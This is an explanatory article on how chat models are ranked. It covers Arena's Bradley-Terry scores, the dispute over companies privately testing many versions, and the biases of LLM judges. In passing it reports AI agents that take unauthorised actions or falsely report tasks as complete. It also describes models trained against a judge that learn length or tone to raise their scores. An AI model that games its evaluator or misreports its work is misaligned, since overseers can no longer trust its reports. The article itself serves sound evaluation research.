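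Arena has to rank hundreds of models, most pairs of which have never been compared directly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counts 243 public models up to April 2025, which makes more than 29,000 possible pairs. Ranking models by their average win rate would be unfair, because a model that happened to face weak opponents would look strong.

Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor one score. If models *i* and *j* have scores *Rᵢ* and *Rⱼ*, the probability that *i* wins is

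$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

The number 400 only sets the scale, which comes from the Elo ratings used in chess. Software finds the scores that make the actual votes as probable as possible, by maximising

$$\sum_{\text{votes}} \log \Pr(\text{winner beats loser})$$

with an additional rule for ties. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 points to every model would change nothing.

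| Lead in points | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Leaderboard points are easier to interpret when converted back into win rates. A model with a ten-point lead would lose almost half its comparisons with the runner-up. Win rates can also be converted into points. Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Labenz's remark that GPT-4.5's 63% win rate on professional queries is worth almost 100 points, and the formula gives 94.

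The method can predict the result of a comparison that never took place. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A leads B by 100 points and C by 200, so it should beat C 76% of the time. This assumes that one number can describe a model's strength against every opponent. That assumption fails if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, because voters prefer each model's style when they see it next to one particular rival. With equal numbers of votes for each pair, the method will give all three models the same score and predict 50% for every pair.

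Arena can add terms to the formula to correct for known biases. From March 2026, it turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two random models partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports two biases in the resulting votes. Voters favoured the model on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the one they had been chatting with. When Arena began counting these votes on 12 May, it added a term for each bias. In outline, the log-odds that the left-hand model A beats model B become

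$$\log\frac{\Pr(A \text{ wins})}{\Pr(B \text{ wins})} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma d + \delta s$$

where the βs are the models' scores on a different scale and *d* is 1 for a vote from one of these chats and 0 otherwise. The term *s* is 1 if only A comes from the same company as the earlier replies, −1 if only B does, and 0 in other cases. The software estimates γ and δ from the votes together with the scores.

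The preference for models from the same company shows that a model's identity can affect people's choices even when its name is hidden. Someone who has chosen to chat with a Claude model may like Claude's style, or a new reply from Claude may fit better with the earlier ones.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

A published score can be unfair even when the blind votes behind it are fair. Singh and colleagues examined data covering about two million Arena comparisons and 42 model providers, and found that a few companies had privately tested several unreleased versions of their models on Arena before publishing a score. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to the release of Llama 4 in April 2025.

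Testing several versions of a model and keeping only the best score is best-of-n selection applied to whole models. A score based on *N* votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of roughly 347/√*N* points, or 11 points for 1,000 votes, ignoring ties and uncertainty about the opponents. If a company tested 27 identical copies of one model with 1,000 votes each and kept the best score, that score would on average be 22 points too high.

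Singh and colleagues supported the argument with simulations and their own submissions. In one experiment they entered the same model twice under different names. Arena's reply gave the scores as 1069 and 1054, with margins of error of 27 and about 20 points. Arena pointed out that the intervals overlap, so the results are no evidence of a real difference. That is correct, since chance alone would produce a gap of 15 points or more in over a third of such tests. But a company that could publish only the higher score would still benefit from chance.

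The two sides disagreed more seriously about the size of the effect. Arena objected to a claim that private testing could add 100 points or more, saying that the simulation behind this figure drew scores from a normal distribution whose variance the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The rough formula above gives a similar figure, about 14 points for the best of 50 identical models with 3,000 votes each. For the best of 50 to be 100 points above average, the scores would need a standard deviation of about 44 points, several times what sampling error would produce with that many votes.

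Scores can vary widely if the versions of a model really differ, but then most of the winner's lead is not luck. Suppose a company tests 27 versions whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, with 3,000 votes each. The winner's measured score will be about 42 points above the average version's, with about 38 of those points real and 4 due to luck. Arena argued along these lines that helping companies find their best model is good.

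The real part of the gain is an advantage with Arena's voters, which may not carry over to other users. It also helps the public only if the company releases the version that won, and Meta did not release the version of Llama 4 that it entered. In a statement that Willison quoted on 8 April 2025, Arena said Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the version that Meta had released.

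Private tests also give companies data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had received 19.2% and 20.4% of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. When they trained models on different amounts of Arena data, raising its share of the training mix from 0% to 70% increased the win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an LLM judge, so the result is weak evidence of how humans would vote. The experiment shows that models can learn to do better on Arena-style prompts, but how much they would improve with real voters is unknown.

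Some of the dispute was about what counts as an open model. Arena objected to the paper's figure of 8.8% for open models and gave 40.9% instead. The paper's figure excluded models such as Llama and Gemma, which have public weights but are not fully open source. Adding the paper's separate estimate for those models gives 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Several of the paper's researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of their own models was getting few comparisons. They disclosed this in the paper. The people who run Arena wrote its reply, and they also have an interest in defending their leaderboard.

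### Arena's rules in late 2026

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, allows companies to test multiple versions before release, as far as Arena's system can handle them. Companies receive these results privately and can withdraw an unreleased model before the test is finished. Once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test, and Arena will publish the score.

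Arena's main safeguard is to collect new votes after a model's release. When a company releases a model it has tested anonymously, Arena labels the score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. In its 2025 reply, Arena planned to do this only if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel, and to require 2,000 new votes. The current rule covers every anonymously tested model but sets no specific number of votes.

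New votes correct a score inflated by lucky votes for the same reason that new data sets let an inspector detect cherry-picked ones in Komiyama and Maehara's simulation. If Arena adds the new votes to the old ones, the bias shrinks gradually. A model chosen for a score that was 14 points too high after 3,000 votes would still have a score about 7 points too high after 3,000 more. Using only the new votes would remove the bias at once but give a wider confidence interval.

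A company can also publish a score shortly before a model's release. It must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and make that model generally available within two weeks. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until Arena can retest it. These conditions address what happened with Llama 4. The 30 April 2026 version of Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, already included them. That version also let companies choose a system prompt for a public model, an option the current page no longer mentions.

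Arena requires every comparison to include at least one public model, and at least 20% of comparisons to be between two public models. Public models typically have equal chances of appearing, with some adjustments. Arena says it reweights the votes so that unequal sampling doesn't bias the scores. But reweighting can't narrow the confidence interval for a rarely shown model or change how much data each company receives. Arena still shares conversations from private tests with the companies to help them improve their models.

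Arena now keeps a public list of retired models, as it promised in 2025. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of the 243 public models had quietly stopped appearing, although Arena listed only 47 as retired. Retirement can distort a ranking when the mix of prompts changes. If coding questions become more common after a strong coding model retires, its score will still reflect the old mix.

### What hidden names leave in place

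Judges who don't know which model wrote a reply can still be swayed by its style. If voters choose the longer of two equally good replies 60% of the time, a model that always writes more than its rivals will gain about 70 points on Arena without being more helpful. Headings, bulleted lists, flattery or a cheerful tone can raise a model's score in the same way.

Under its former name, LMArena described statistical methods for separating tone and formatting from other parts of people's preferences. One approach is to add style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

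$$\log\frac{\Pr(A \text{ wins})}{\Pr(B \text{ wins})} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma(\ell_A - \ell_B)$$

Here ℓ is a measure of style, such as the logarithm of a reply's length, and γ is how strongly it affects votes. The βs estimate how the models would compare if their replies had the same length. This can overcorrect. If a reply is longer because it includes a necessary step that the other left out, voters have a good reason to prefer it, but the formula may attribute part of that preference to length. A user who will read the replies at their original length may care more about the unadjusted scores.

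The prompts can also differ from those a particular reader would send. Arena's prompts are whatever its visitors choose to ask. When Arena added votes from ordinary chats in May 2026, the mix shifted towards longer and harder prompts, coding, and following instructions. A shift like this can change a model's overall win rate even if the model stays the same. For example, if model A wins 70% of coding comparisons and 45% of all others, its overall win rate is 50% when coding makes up a fifth of the prompts and 60% when it makes up three-fifths. Separate results for each category help, provided each category has enough votes.

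An average can hide disagreement between judges as well. A win rate of 60% could mean that everyone prefers A slightly more often than B, or that 60% of people always prefer A and the rest always prefer B. In the second case, a reader in the minority should choose B. A tester can distinguish the two cases by having the same people judge many pairs and giving some pairs to several judges.

After Karpathy's poll, some people blamed the voters. Mowshowitz quotes Peter Wildeford, who said that ranking models by writing quality requires people to recognise good writing, and that many are not good at it. Whether this is a fault in the test depends on its purpose, since a company that writes jokes for the public should ask the public, while a literary magazine should ask its editors. A test report should therefore describe the judges as carefully as the prompts.

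Voters also can't penalise a mistake they don't notice. People often ask a chat model about things they don't know, and a confident false answer may look better than "I'm not sure". On its launch page for GPT-4.5, OpenAI reported a separate test of factual accuracy that used short questions with known answers. GPT-4.5 gave a false answer to 37.1% of them and GPT-4o to 61.8%. A tester can reduce the problem by giving judges a verified answer or enough time to check the facts.

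Errors are even harder to see when a model works as an agent, using software to carry out a long task, because the user may see only a message saying the work is done. In June 2026 Arena opened a separate leaderboard for agents, which ranks them partly by how often users have to retry or correct them. In October it added an index of failures, including unauthorised actions and false reports that a task is complete.

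## Automated judging by language models

Human judgments take a long time to collect. Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026), in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, tested how well 20 open models fill gaps in stories. Two annotators each rated 300 completions, spending an average of eight minutes on each. At that speed, one person would need about 85 years of full-time work to rate all 1.28 million completions in the experiment. The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini rate them instead.

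An LLM judge can replace the people in a blind preference test, but the tester still has to draw prompts from a stated population, keep every response and hide the models' names. Because each verdict is cheap, the tester can use thousands of prompts, which reduces the effect of chance and makes it easier to cover the range of things users ask about. However, the judge's verdicts may differ from people's in a consistent direction.

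### Running an automated comparison

For each prompt, software sends the judge instructions, the prompt and the two responses, labelled A and B. The blog post *Exploring Biases in GPT-4o, Claude, and Qwen2.5 Judgements* (2025) prints a typical set of instructions. They tell the judge to give an impartial verdict based on qualities such as accuracy and conciseness, to ignore the order and length of the responses, and to answer in a format that software can read. In that post, the judge also got an ideal answer for reference, which helps when a question has a right answer.

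A judge can also score each response separately, for example out of ten. With 20 models, this takes 20 judgements per prompt, while comparing every pair takes 190. But an LLM judge can use a scale as inconsistently as people do, which is a reason to have it choose between two responses instead.

In a careful test, the judge sees each pair twice, once with A first and once with B first. If a verdict counts as 1 for a win by A, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, A's win rate over *N* pairs is

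$$w = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(s_i^{AB} + s_i^{BA}\right)$$

where the two scores for pair *i* come from the two orders. A judge that always chooses the first response gives each model half a win.

Collecting the 4,900 comparisons needed to tell a 52% win rate from an even split would be a large project with human judges. With an LLM judge, it takes only 9,800 requests, including a second request for each comparison with the answers in reverse order. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. These models cost 37 times less than the 2026 LLM judges in the same tests.

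### GPT-4 as a judge in 2023

*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) used both GPT-4 and human judges to evaluate Guanaco, the chat model whose "cherries" and "lemons" appeared earlier. All the models are now obsolete, but the evaluation still shows several weaknesses of automated judging.

In the first test, GPT-4 saw ChatGPT's response and another model's response to each of 80 prompts and gave both a score out of ten. The researchers expressed each model's total as a percentage of ChatGPT's. Guanaco 65B, the largest version, appeared to be behind ChatGPT when ChatGPT's responses came first (96.7%) and ahead when its own did (101.9%). The researchers reported the average, 99.3%, with a margin of error of 4.4 points. Order mattered even more for some weaker models, one of which went from 37.0% to 59.6%.

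In the second test, GPT-4 chose the better response or declared a tie. The researchers turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, which use the same scale as Arena's scores. They also had people judge responses to the 80 prompts, and had GPT-4 judge responses to another 953 prompts in several languages.

| Model | Human judges, 80 prompts | GPT-4, 80 prompts | GPT-4, 953 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1176 | 1348 | 1294 |
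| Guanaco 65B | 1023 | 1022 | 1008 |
| ChatGPT | 916 | 966 | 1015 |
| Guanaco 7B | 1010 | 879 | 860 |

GPT-4 rated its own responses 172 Elo points higher than human judges did. Against an opponent rated 1000, GPT-4 would win 88% of the time according to its own ratings and 73% according to the human ratings. The rankings also differed for Guanaco 7B, the smallest version of Guanaco. Human judges ranked it third of eight models, and GPT-4 ranked it last.

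On the smaller set of 80 prompts, GPT-4's verdicts put Guanaco 65B ahead of ChatGPT by 56 points, equivalent to a win rate of about 58%. On the larger set of 953 prompts, ChatGPT was ahead by 7 points. The researchers collected human votes only for the smaller set, so they needed a low-cost judge to discover this reversal.

On individual examples, GPT-4 often disagreed with the majority of the human judges. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

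$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.25 between GPT-4 and the human majority, and 0.42 among the human judges themselves. If wins for each side and ties were equally common, these values would mean agreement on 50% and 61% of examples. The human judges often disagreed with each other, but that doesn't fully explain GPT-4's disagreement with them.

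The published model ratings based on GPT-4's verdicts on 80 prompts had margins of error of only one point. These margins came from recalculating the ratings with the same verdicts in 10,000 random orders, so they didn't account for the choice of prompts or for errors by the judge. Each model was compared with rivals 560 times on those prompts, which gives a margin of about 29 points by the rough formula used earlier for Arena scores, before counting any bias in the judge.

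### Position bias

The simplest way to measure position bias is to swap the responses and count how often the verdict changes. Some changes are only noise, because a judge may also change its verdict when it sees the same order twice. Lukassen and colleagues therefore sent the original prompts twice and calculated

$$E = \mathrm{CR} - \mathrm{RR}$$

where CR is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the prompt is repeated and RR is the share that stay the same after the swap. If a judge repeats 95% of its verdicts but keeps only 80% after a swap, the order accounts for about 15 percentage points of the changes.

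Older judges often had severe position bias. In the January 2025 blog post, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5 14B each chose the first response about 75% of the time, despite instructions to ignore the order. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from four older open model families and found that 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the responses swapped places.

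A reversal rate above 50% is hard to explain by noise alone. Suppose a judge has no position bias and picks the response it favours with probability *p* each time. Its two verdicts will conflict with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 50%. If the judge instead ignores the content and picks the first response with probability *q*, the two verdicts will name different models with probability

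$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

The judge from Google's Gemma 2 family reversed its verdict on 78.8% of pairs when the two responses swapped places. A judge that ignored the content would have to choose the first response about 88% of the time to reverse that often.

Current LLM judges are much less affected by the order of the responses. Lukassen and colleagues tested five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that swapping the responses hardly ever changed their verdicts. Swapping still changed the verdicts of all eight typed decision models, so a tester who chooses one to save money should pay to run each comparison in both orders.

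Showing the judge both orders stops position bias from favouring either model, but it doesn't reveal which response the judge would have preferred without the bias. Suppose a judge reverses its verdict on 40% of pairs and prefers model A on 70% of the rest. Counting reversals as ties, worth half a win each, gives A a win rate of 62%. Dropping them gives 70%, but the remaining pairs may be unusual, for instance because one response was obviously worse. Testers should report how often the verdict reversed so that readers can see how much these ties affect the result.

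### Length bias

Counting how often a judge chooses the longer response is a poor test of length bias, because the longer response may really be better or worse. In the January 2025 blog post, the judges chose the longer response only about 15% to 20% of the time. They may have been right, because the task was to make small changes to code for drawing charts, and longer responses often included changes nobody had asked for.

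A better test changes the length while keeping the content the same. In the benchmark that Lukassen and colleagues used, GPT-4 Turbo padded the worse of two responses without improving it. A judge that switches its preference to the padded response has a length bias. Lukassen and colleagues also padded the better response because some judges may dislike padding, which can cause an error only when the better response is the longer one.

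Recent judges can still favor longer responses. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text and found them even more vulnerable to length than to position, with some strongly preferring the wordier of two responses that meant the same thing. Judges may also assess wordiness differently from people. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), LLM judges and people rated how wordy responses were. The judges' ratings correlated with actual length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's. This suggests that people took more account of whether the words were needed, though it doesn't show that the judges preferred long responses.

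The usual remedy is a length-controlled win rate, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024 for AlpacaEval, a benchmark with an LLM judge. It estimates how often the judge would prefer model A if both models' responses were the same length. Like Arena's style correction, it includes a length term in the log-odds that A wins. Setting that term to zero leaves β, the log-odds for responses of equal length, which gives the length-controlled win rate:

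$$w_{LC} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta}}$$

Suppose A wins 65% of comparisons, which is a log-odds of 0.62, and its responses are always longer by the same amount. If the length term contributes 0.40 of that, β is the remaining 0.22, and the length-controlled win rate is about 55%.

The tester needs pairs with different length gaps to estimate the length term. If A's responses were always longer by the same amount, the tester couldn't separate length from quality using the verdicts for this pair of models, and would have to estimate the term from comparisons between other models. The adjustment can also overcorrect, as Arena's can, and it doesn't correct for other features, so a judge biased toward headings or a confident tone will still reward them.

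### Self-preference

GPT-4 rated its own responses highly in 2023, which suggests self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own writing. Comparison with human ratings is important because a judge that usually prefers its own responses may be right. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that those responses may be better.

Awuni and colleagues separated the two explanations without having people rate every response. They compared responses from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 model families on 194 prompts. A judge from each family assessed every pair in both orders, for 9,312 judgements in total. No judge assessed its own writing, so the experiment measured judges' preference for their own family's responses.

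To test whether judges favour their own model family, the researchers took one family's responses at a time and compared how much support they got from different judges. Simply measuring how much each judge favoured its own family over others mostly reflected differences in response quality. By that measure, Qwen's judge had a bias of 16 percentage points and Yi's had almost none, but Qwen's responses were the strongest in the experiment and Yi's the weakest.

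| Family of the responses | Win rate with the same family's judge | Average with the other three judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

(Llama's difference is calculated from unrounded figures.) Every family did better with its own judge, by 6.7 points on average. For comparison, half of the gaps between neighbouring models in AlpacaEval's top ten in May 2026 were about one point or less.

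The preference may come partly from familiarity. The judges predicted text from their own family more easily, and controlling for this reduced the measured association between family and preference by 61%. Awuni and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove familiarity caused the preference, since easily predicted text might also be better.

The effect also depends on the task. In the January 2025 blog post, judges chose their own code about half the time. The author suggests that a model's preferences mattered little because there were few ways to write a correct answer.

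To reduce self-preference, testers can use judges from several model families and avoid judges related to either candidate. When one judge on Awuni and colleagues' panel shared a family with one of the candidates, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel.

A panel also gives less independent evidence than its size suggests. By the formula used earlier for several votes on the same pair, nine judges whose verdicts correlate at 0.4 are worth about two independent ones. Adding judges will not remove a bias they all share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* found such a bias when it compared models' questionnaire answers about their own behaviour with ratings of samples of that behaviour. LLM judges' ratings matched the models' self-descriptions, but ratings by people who read the same samples did not.

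### Changing the judge

Hossain and colleagues found that changing the judge could change which model ranked first. They had models reason step by step before filling gaps in stories, and two LLM judges scored a tenth of the completions from 1 to 5.

| Model | Score from GPT-4.1-mini | Score from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo | 4.28 | 4.22 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 4.15 | 4.40 |

GPT-4.1-mini scored Mistral-Nemo 0.13 higher than OLMo-2-13B on average, while the other judge put OLMo-2-13B ahead by 0.18. Repeating the test with GPT-4.1-mini alone would probably not have revealed this disagreement. Across five sets of completions, its average score for each model had a standard deviation of only about 0.03, so more runs would have made Mistral-Nemo's lead look more certain.

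The experiment doesn't show which judge was right. The researchers compared GPT-4.1-mini's scores with human scores and found moderate correlations, averaging 0.60 with one annotator and 0.56 with the other, but didn't do the same for Gemini. Changing the judge doesn't always change the result. In another comparison, both judges put Gemma-2-2B ahead of DeepSeek-Qwen-32B by 0.22 points.

More judgements reduce random error but not the judge's systematic error. Suppose people like two models equally, but a judge prefers the first model's style and picks it 60% of the time. If 50 judgements produce that result, the 95% confidence interval runs from 46% to 74%, which includes the 50% win rate people would give. With 10,000 judgements, the interval runs from 59% to 61%, which measures the judge's preference more precisely but excludes people's 50% win rate.

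### Correcting for the judge's errors

A tester can correct the win rate if they know how often the judge disagrees with people. Suppose there are no ties and the judge agrees with the human verdict with probability *a*, whichever model people prefer. If people prefer model A on a share *W* of pairs, the judge will choose A in two situations. It will agree with people on a share *aW* of pairs, and it will wrongly choose A on a share (1 − *a*)(1 − *W*). The judge's win rate for A is therefore

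$$w = aW + (1-a)(1-W)$$

Solving for *W* gives

$$W = \frac{w - (1-a)}{2a - 1}$$

If the judge agrees with people 80% of the time and gives A a win rate of 56%, the corrected win rate is (0.56 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 60%. The judge's mistakes pull the measured win rate towards 50%, and the correction reverses this. If the judge agrees with people only 50% of the time, it is guessing, and the true win rate can't be recovered from its verdicts.

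The formula assumes that the judge makes mistakes equally often in both directions. Length bias breaks this assumption if A writes longer responses, and self-preference breaks it if A is from the same model family as the judge. The assumption can also fail without either bias. For example, if A's better responses are mostly on coding prompts and B's are mostly on poetry, a judge that assesses code more accurately than poetry will be right more often when A's response is better.

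Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a more general formula that allows two rates of agreement. If *q₁* is the probability that the judge agrees when people prefer A, and *q₀* is the probability when they prefer B,

$$W = \frac{w + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

When both probabilities equal *a*, this is the same as the simpler formula.

The simple formula can make the result worse when the judge's error rates are unequal. Suppose people prefer each of two models, A and B, half the time, and the judge agrees with them 90% of the time when they prefer A but only 70% when they prefer B. The judge then agrees with people 80% of the time overall and gives A a win rate of 60%. The simple formula changes the 60% to 67%, which is further from the true rate of 50%. The general formula gives 50%.

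Neither formula as written allows for ties. Lee and colleagues extend the method to several categories by estimating how often the judge gives each verdict for each human verdict. With wins, losses and ties, this requires estimating nine probabilities, which takes more human labels.

### Why human-labelled pairs are still necessary

Testers can't determine *q₁* and *q₀* from the judge's verdicts alone. A 60% win rate could come from an accurate judge and a better model, or from a biased judge and two equal models. Testers therefore need some pairs that both people and the judge have assessed, preferably a random sample from the comparison itself.

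Suppose a tester has 100 such pairs and unlimited verdicts from the judge. The true win rate is 60%, and the judge agrees with people 80% of the time in both directions. The precision of the result depends on how the tester uses the human labels:

| Method | Approximate 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Simple correction, assuming equal errors | 3 points |
| General correction | 13 points |
| Human labels alone | 10 points |
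| Human labels combined with the judge's verdicts | 8 points |

The simple correction looks by far the most precise, but only because it assumes the errors are equal without checking. The general correction does worse than ignoring the judge and counting the 100 human votes. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge with equal errors has to agree with people at least 85% of the time before the general correction can beat the same number of human votes alone.

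None of the seven language models tested as judges on old Chatbot Arena comparisons was accurate enough, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, so whether a judge is accurate enough depends on the task as well as the model.

The last method in the table starts with the human win rate and uses the judge to adjust for luck in the choice of labelled pairs. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested a version called PPI++:

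$$\hat{W} = H + \lambda\,(w_{\text{all}} - w_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here *H* is the human win rate on the labelled pairs, and the other two win rates are the judge's on all pairs and on the labelled ones. The weight λ is larger when the judge is more informative, and it approaches zero when the judge is useless, leaving only the human votes. Suppose people prefer A on 63 of the 100 labelled pairs, while the judge gives A 58% of those pairs and 56% of all pairs. The labelled pairs seem to have favoured A slightly, so with λ at about 0.58, the estimate falls from 63% to about 62%.

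Lee and colleagues also tested their correction on human votes from Chatbot Arena. They used a tenth of the votes to estimate GPT-4.1-mini's error rates and the rest to check the corrected win rates of six early chat models. The correction reduced the average error for all six. The 95% confidence intervals contained the correct win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, which is too wide to distinguish two similar models.

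### Errors that depend on the model

Testers who measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every new model can get badly wrong results, as Fiedler shows. He compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers, using Mistral Large to mark each answer right or wrong. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind.

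The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler measured its performance with *J* = *q₀* + *q₁* − 1, where *q₀* is the judge's accuracy on wrong answers and *q₁* is its accuracy on right ones. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't tell right answers from wrong ones. It was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

When Fiedler corrected both scores with one shared set of error rates, the result got worse. Gemma now appeared to be 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49 points, even though it was ahead. The general correction with separate error rates for each model gave an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++, also with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at about 15 points.

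Fiedler recommends that testers report *J* for each model, with confidence intervals, and make weaker claims when it is low or differs between models. Even favourable figures don't guarantee a good correction. On mathematics questions, the difference in the judge's performance on the two models could have been chance, but applying the same correction to both still turned a near-tie into a clear win for Qwen.

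Human labels can contain mistakes too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that if testers treat human labels as the truth, they measure the judge's agreement with the annotator, not its accuracy. For example, if an annotator is right 90% of the time and a judge 85%, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on only 78% of examples. The judge will look less accurate than it is, and the correction for its errors will be too large. This matters most for questions of fact. If the aim is to learn what people prefer, their votes are what is being measured, provided that the voters resemble the people who will use the model.

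### Models tuned to the judge

A judge can become less reliable once developers use it to improve their models. A developer might generate several replies to each prompt, have the judge choose the best, and train the model to write more like the chosen ones. The model will learn whatever raises its chance of being chosen, which will include real quality but may also include length, formatting or tone. Anthropic's 2022 chat model, described earlier, may have learned to raise its preference model's scores in this way.

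Suppose a judge used to agree with people 80% of the time, whichever model they preferred. A developer then trains a new version of a model that writes longer replies, which people like just as much as the old ones. If the extra length skews the judge's errors in the new version's favour, as in the earlier example, the judge will give it a 60% win rate even though it has not improved. Correcting with the old 80% figure will raise that to 67%.

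A length-controlled win rate might catch this example, but training can exploit features nobody has thought to control for. Lukassen and colleagues found that rewriting the better response in an emotional tone lowered a typical typed decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. With such a judge, a developer could therefore raise its win rate against a rival model that writes emotionally just by making its own model sound calmer.

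A candidate model can also gain an advantage from training on text written by the judge model or a related one, an effect researchers call preference leakage. Testing with a judge from another model family helps if the two judges have different biases. To find out whether people notice any improvement, the developer needs new human votes on the tuned model's responses, because votes on the previous version can't show how the judge's errors have changed.

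## What individual examples can establish

A win rate from human or LLM judges is the right evidence that one model is better than another. Some other claims in launch pages and reviews need much less evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "The model can do this" | One genuine case |
| "It does this often" | A rate over a stated set of prompts |
| "A is better than B" | A win rate |
| "This is how they differ" | A pattern found in examples, then counted on new prompts |

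### What one case proves

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked an early Anthropic chat model whether five is greater than seven, and it replied that five was the higher number. That exchange proves the model could get a trivial question wrong, and would prove it even if the researchers had tried a thousand other questions first.

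Successes need more care, because a lucky guess can look like knowledge. A model that picks at random from four options is right a quarter of the time. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for a correct proof of a hard theorem, so the proof would still be evidence of ability even if the model had failed 999 times before.

A single example is weak evidence of a model's success rate, even when nobody selected it. If a model succeeds on one random prompt, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that its success rate is above 5%. If it succeeds on all of *n* random prompts, the lower limit is 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 37% for three prompts and 74% for ten.

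Many side-by-side comparisons also imply that the losing model *can't* do the task, but a single failure doesn't prove that, as the GPT-3 example about computer code showed. Even after 20 failures in a row, a success rate of up to 14% is still plausible.

One pair of replies is weak evidence that model A is better than model B. OpenAI's two replies about a failed test prove that GPT-4.5 can be brief and warm and that the older model can produce a list, but they don't show which model people would usually prefer. A single pair can refute only a claim that allows no exceptions, such as "the new model always writes better poems", and few authors make such claims.

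### Finding a pattern and then counting it

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) compares two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the stable release and a September 2025 preview. The researchers collected both versions' replies to 1,000 prompts from real users. A language model described the differences between each pair of replies, and software grouped similar descriptions into hypotheses, which the researchers tested on 500 other prompts.

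One hypothesis was that the preview used more tables. When the researchers counted, they found tables in 0.7% of the stable version's responses and 13.9% of the preview's. The share of responses with mathematical notation rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. Google had not documented either change.

A reader of one random pair would probably have missed the tables, because only about 13% of pairs would have a table in the preview's response but not in the stable version's. A random sample of three pairs would include at least one such pair about a third of the time, and a sample of 20 would include one about 94% of the time.

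Reading more pairs also produces more coincidences. Suppose someone reads ten pairs of responses from two identical models and compares them on 50 traits, such as warmth or the use of headings. If each trait is equally likely to be stronger in either response, a given trait has a 5.5% chance of being stronger in model A's response in at least eight of the ten pairs. If the traits are also independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the 50 will show this pattern.

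Testing a pattern on new prompts shows whether it holds beyond the examples that suggested it. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a method that divides the prompts into two groups. A language model reads pairs of responses to prompts in the first group, typically 20 pairs, and proposes a difference. The method then tests that difference only on pairs from the second group.

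### Why researchers still read examples

A person or program has to notice a pattern before anyone can count it. Bai and colleagues wrote that their research "depends essentially on qualitative evaluations", even when they were working towards a number. For example, crowdworkers preferred the chat model's replies to those of professional writers 56% of the time, but when the researchers read the prompts the writers had written, they thought many were "softball questions". They expected that people who had spent tens or hundreds of hours with the model could write questions on which humans would win more often. They also found that the model's account of the origin of the word "gaol" contained subtle mistakes that most readers would miss without a reference book.

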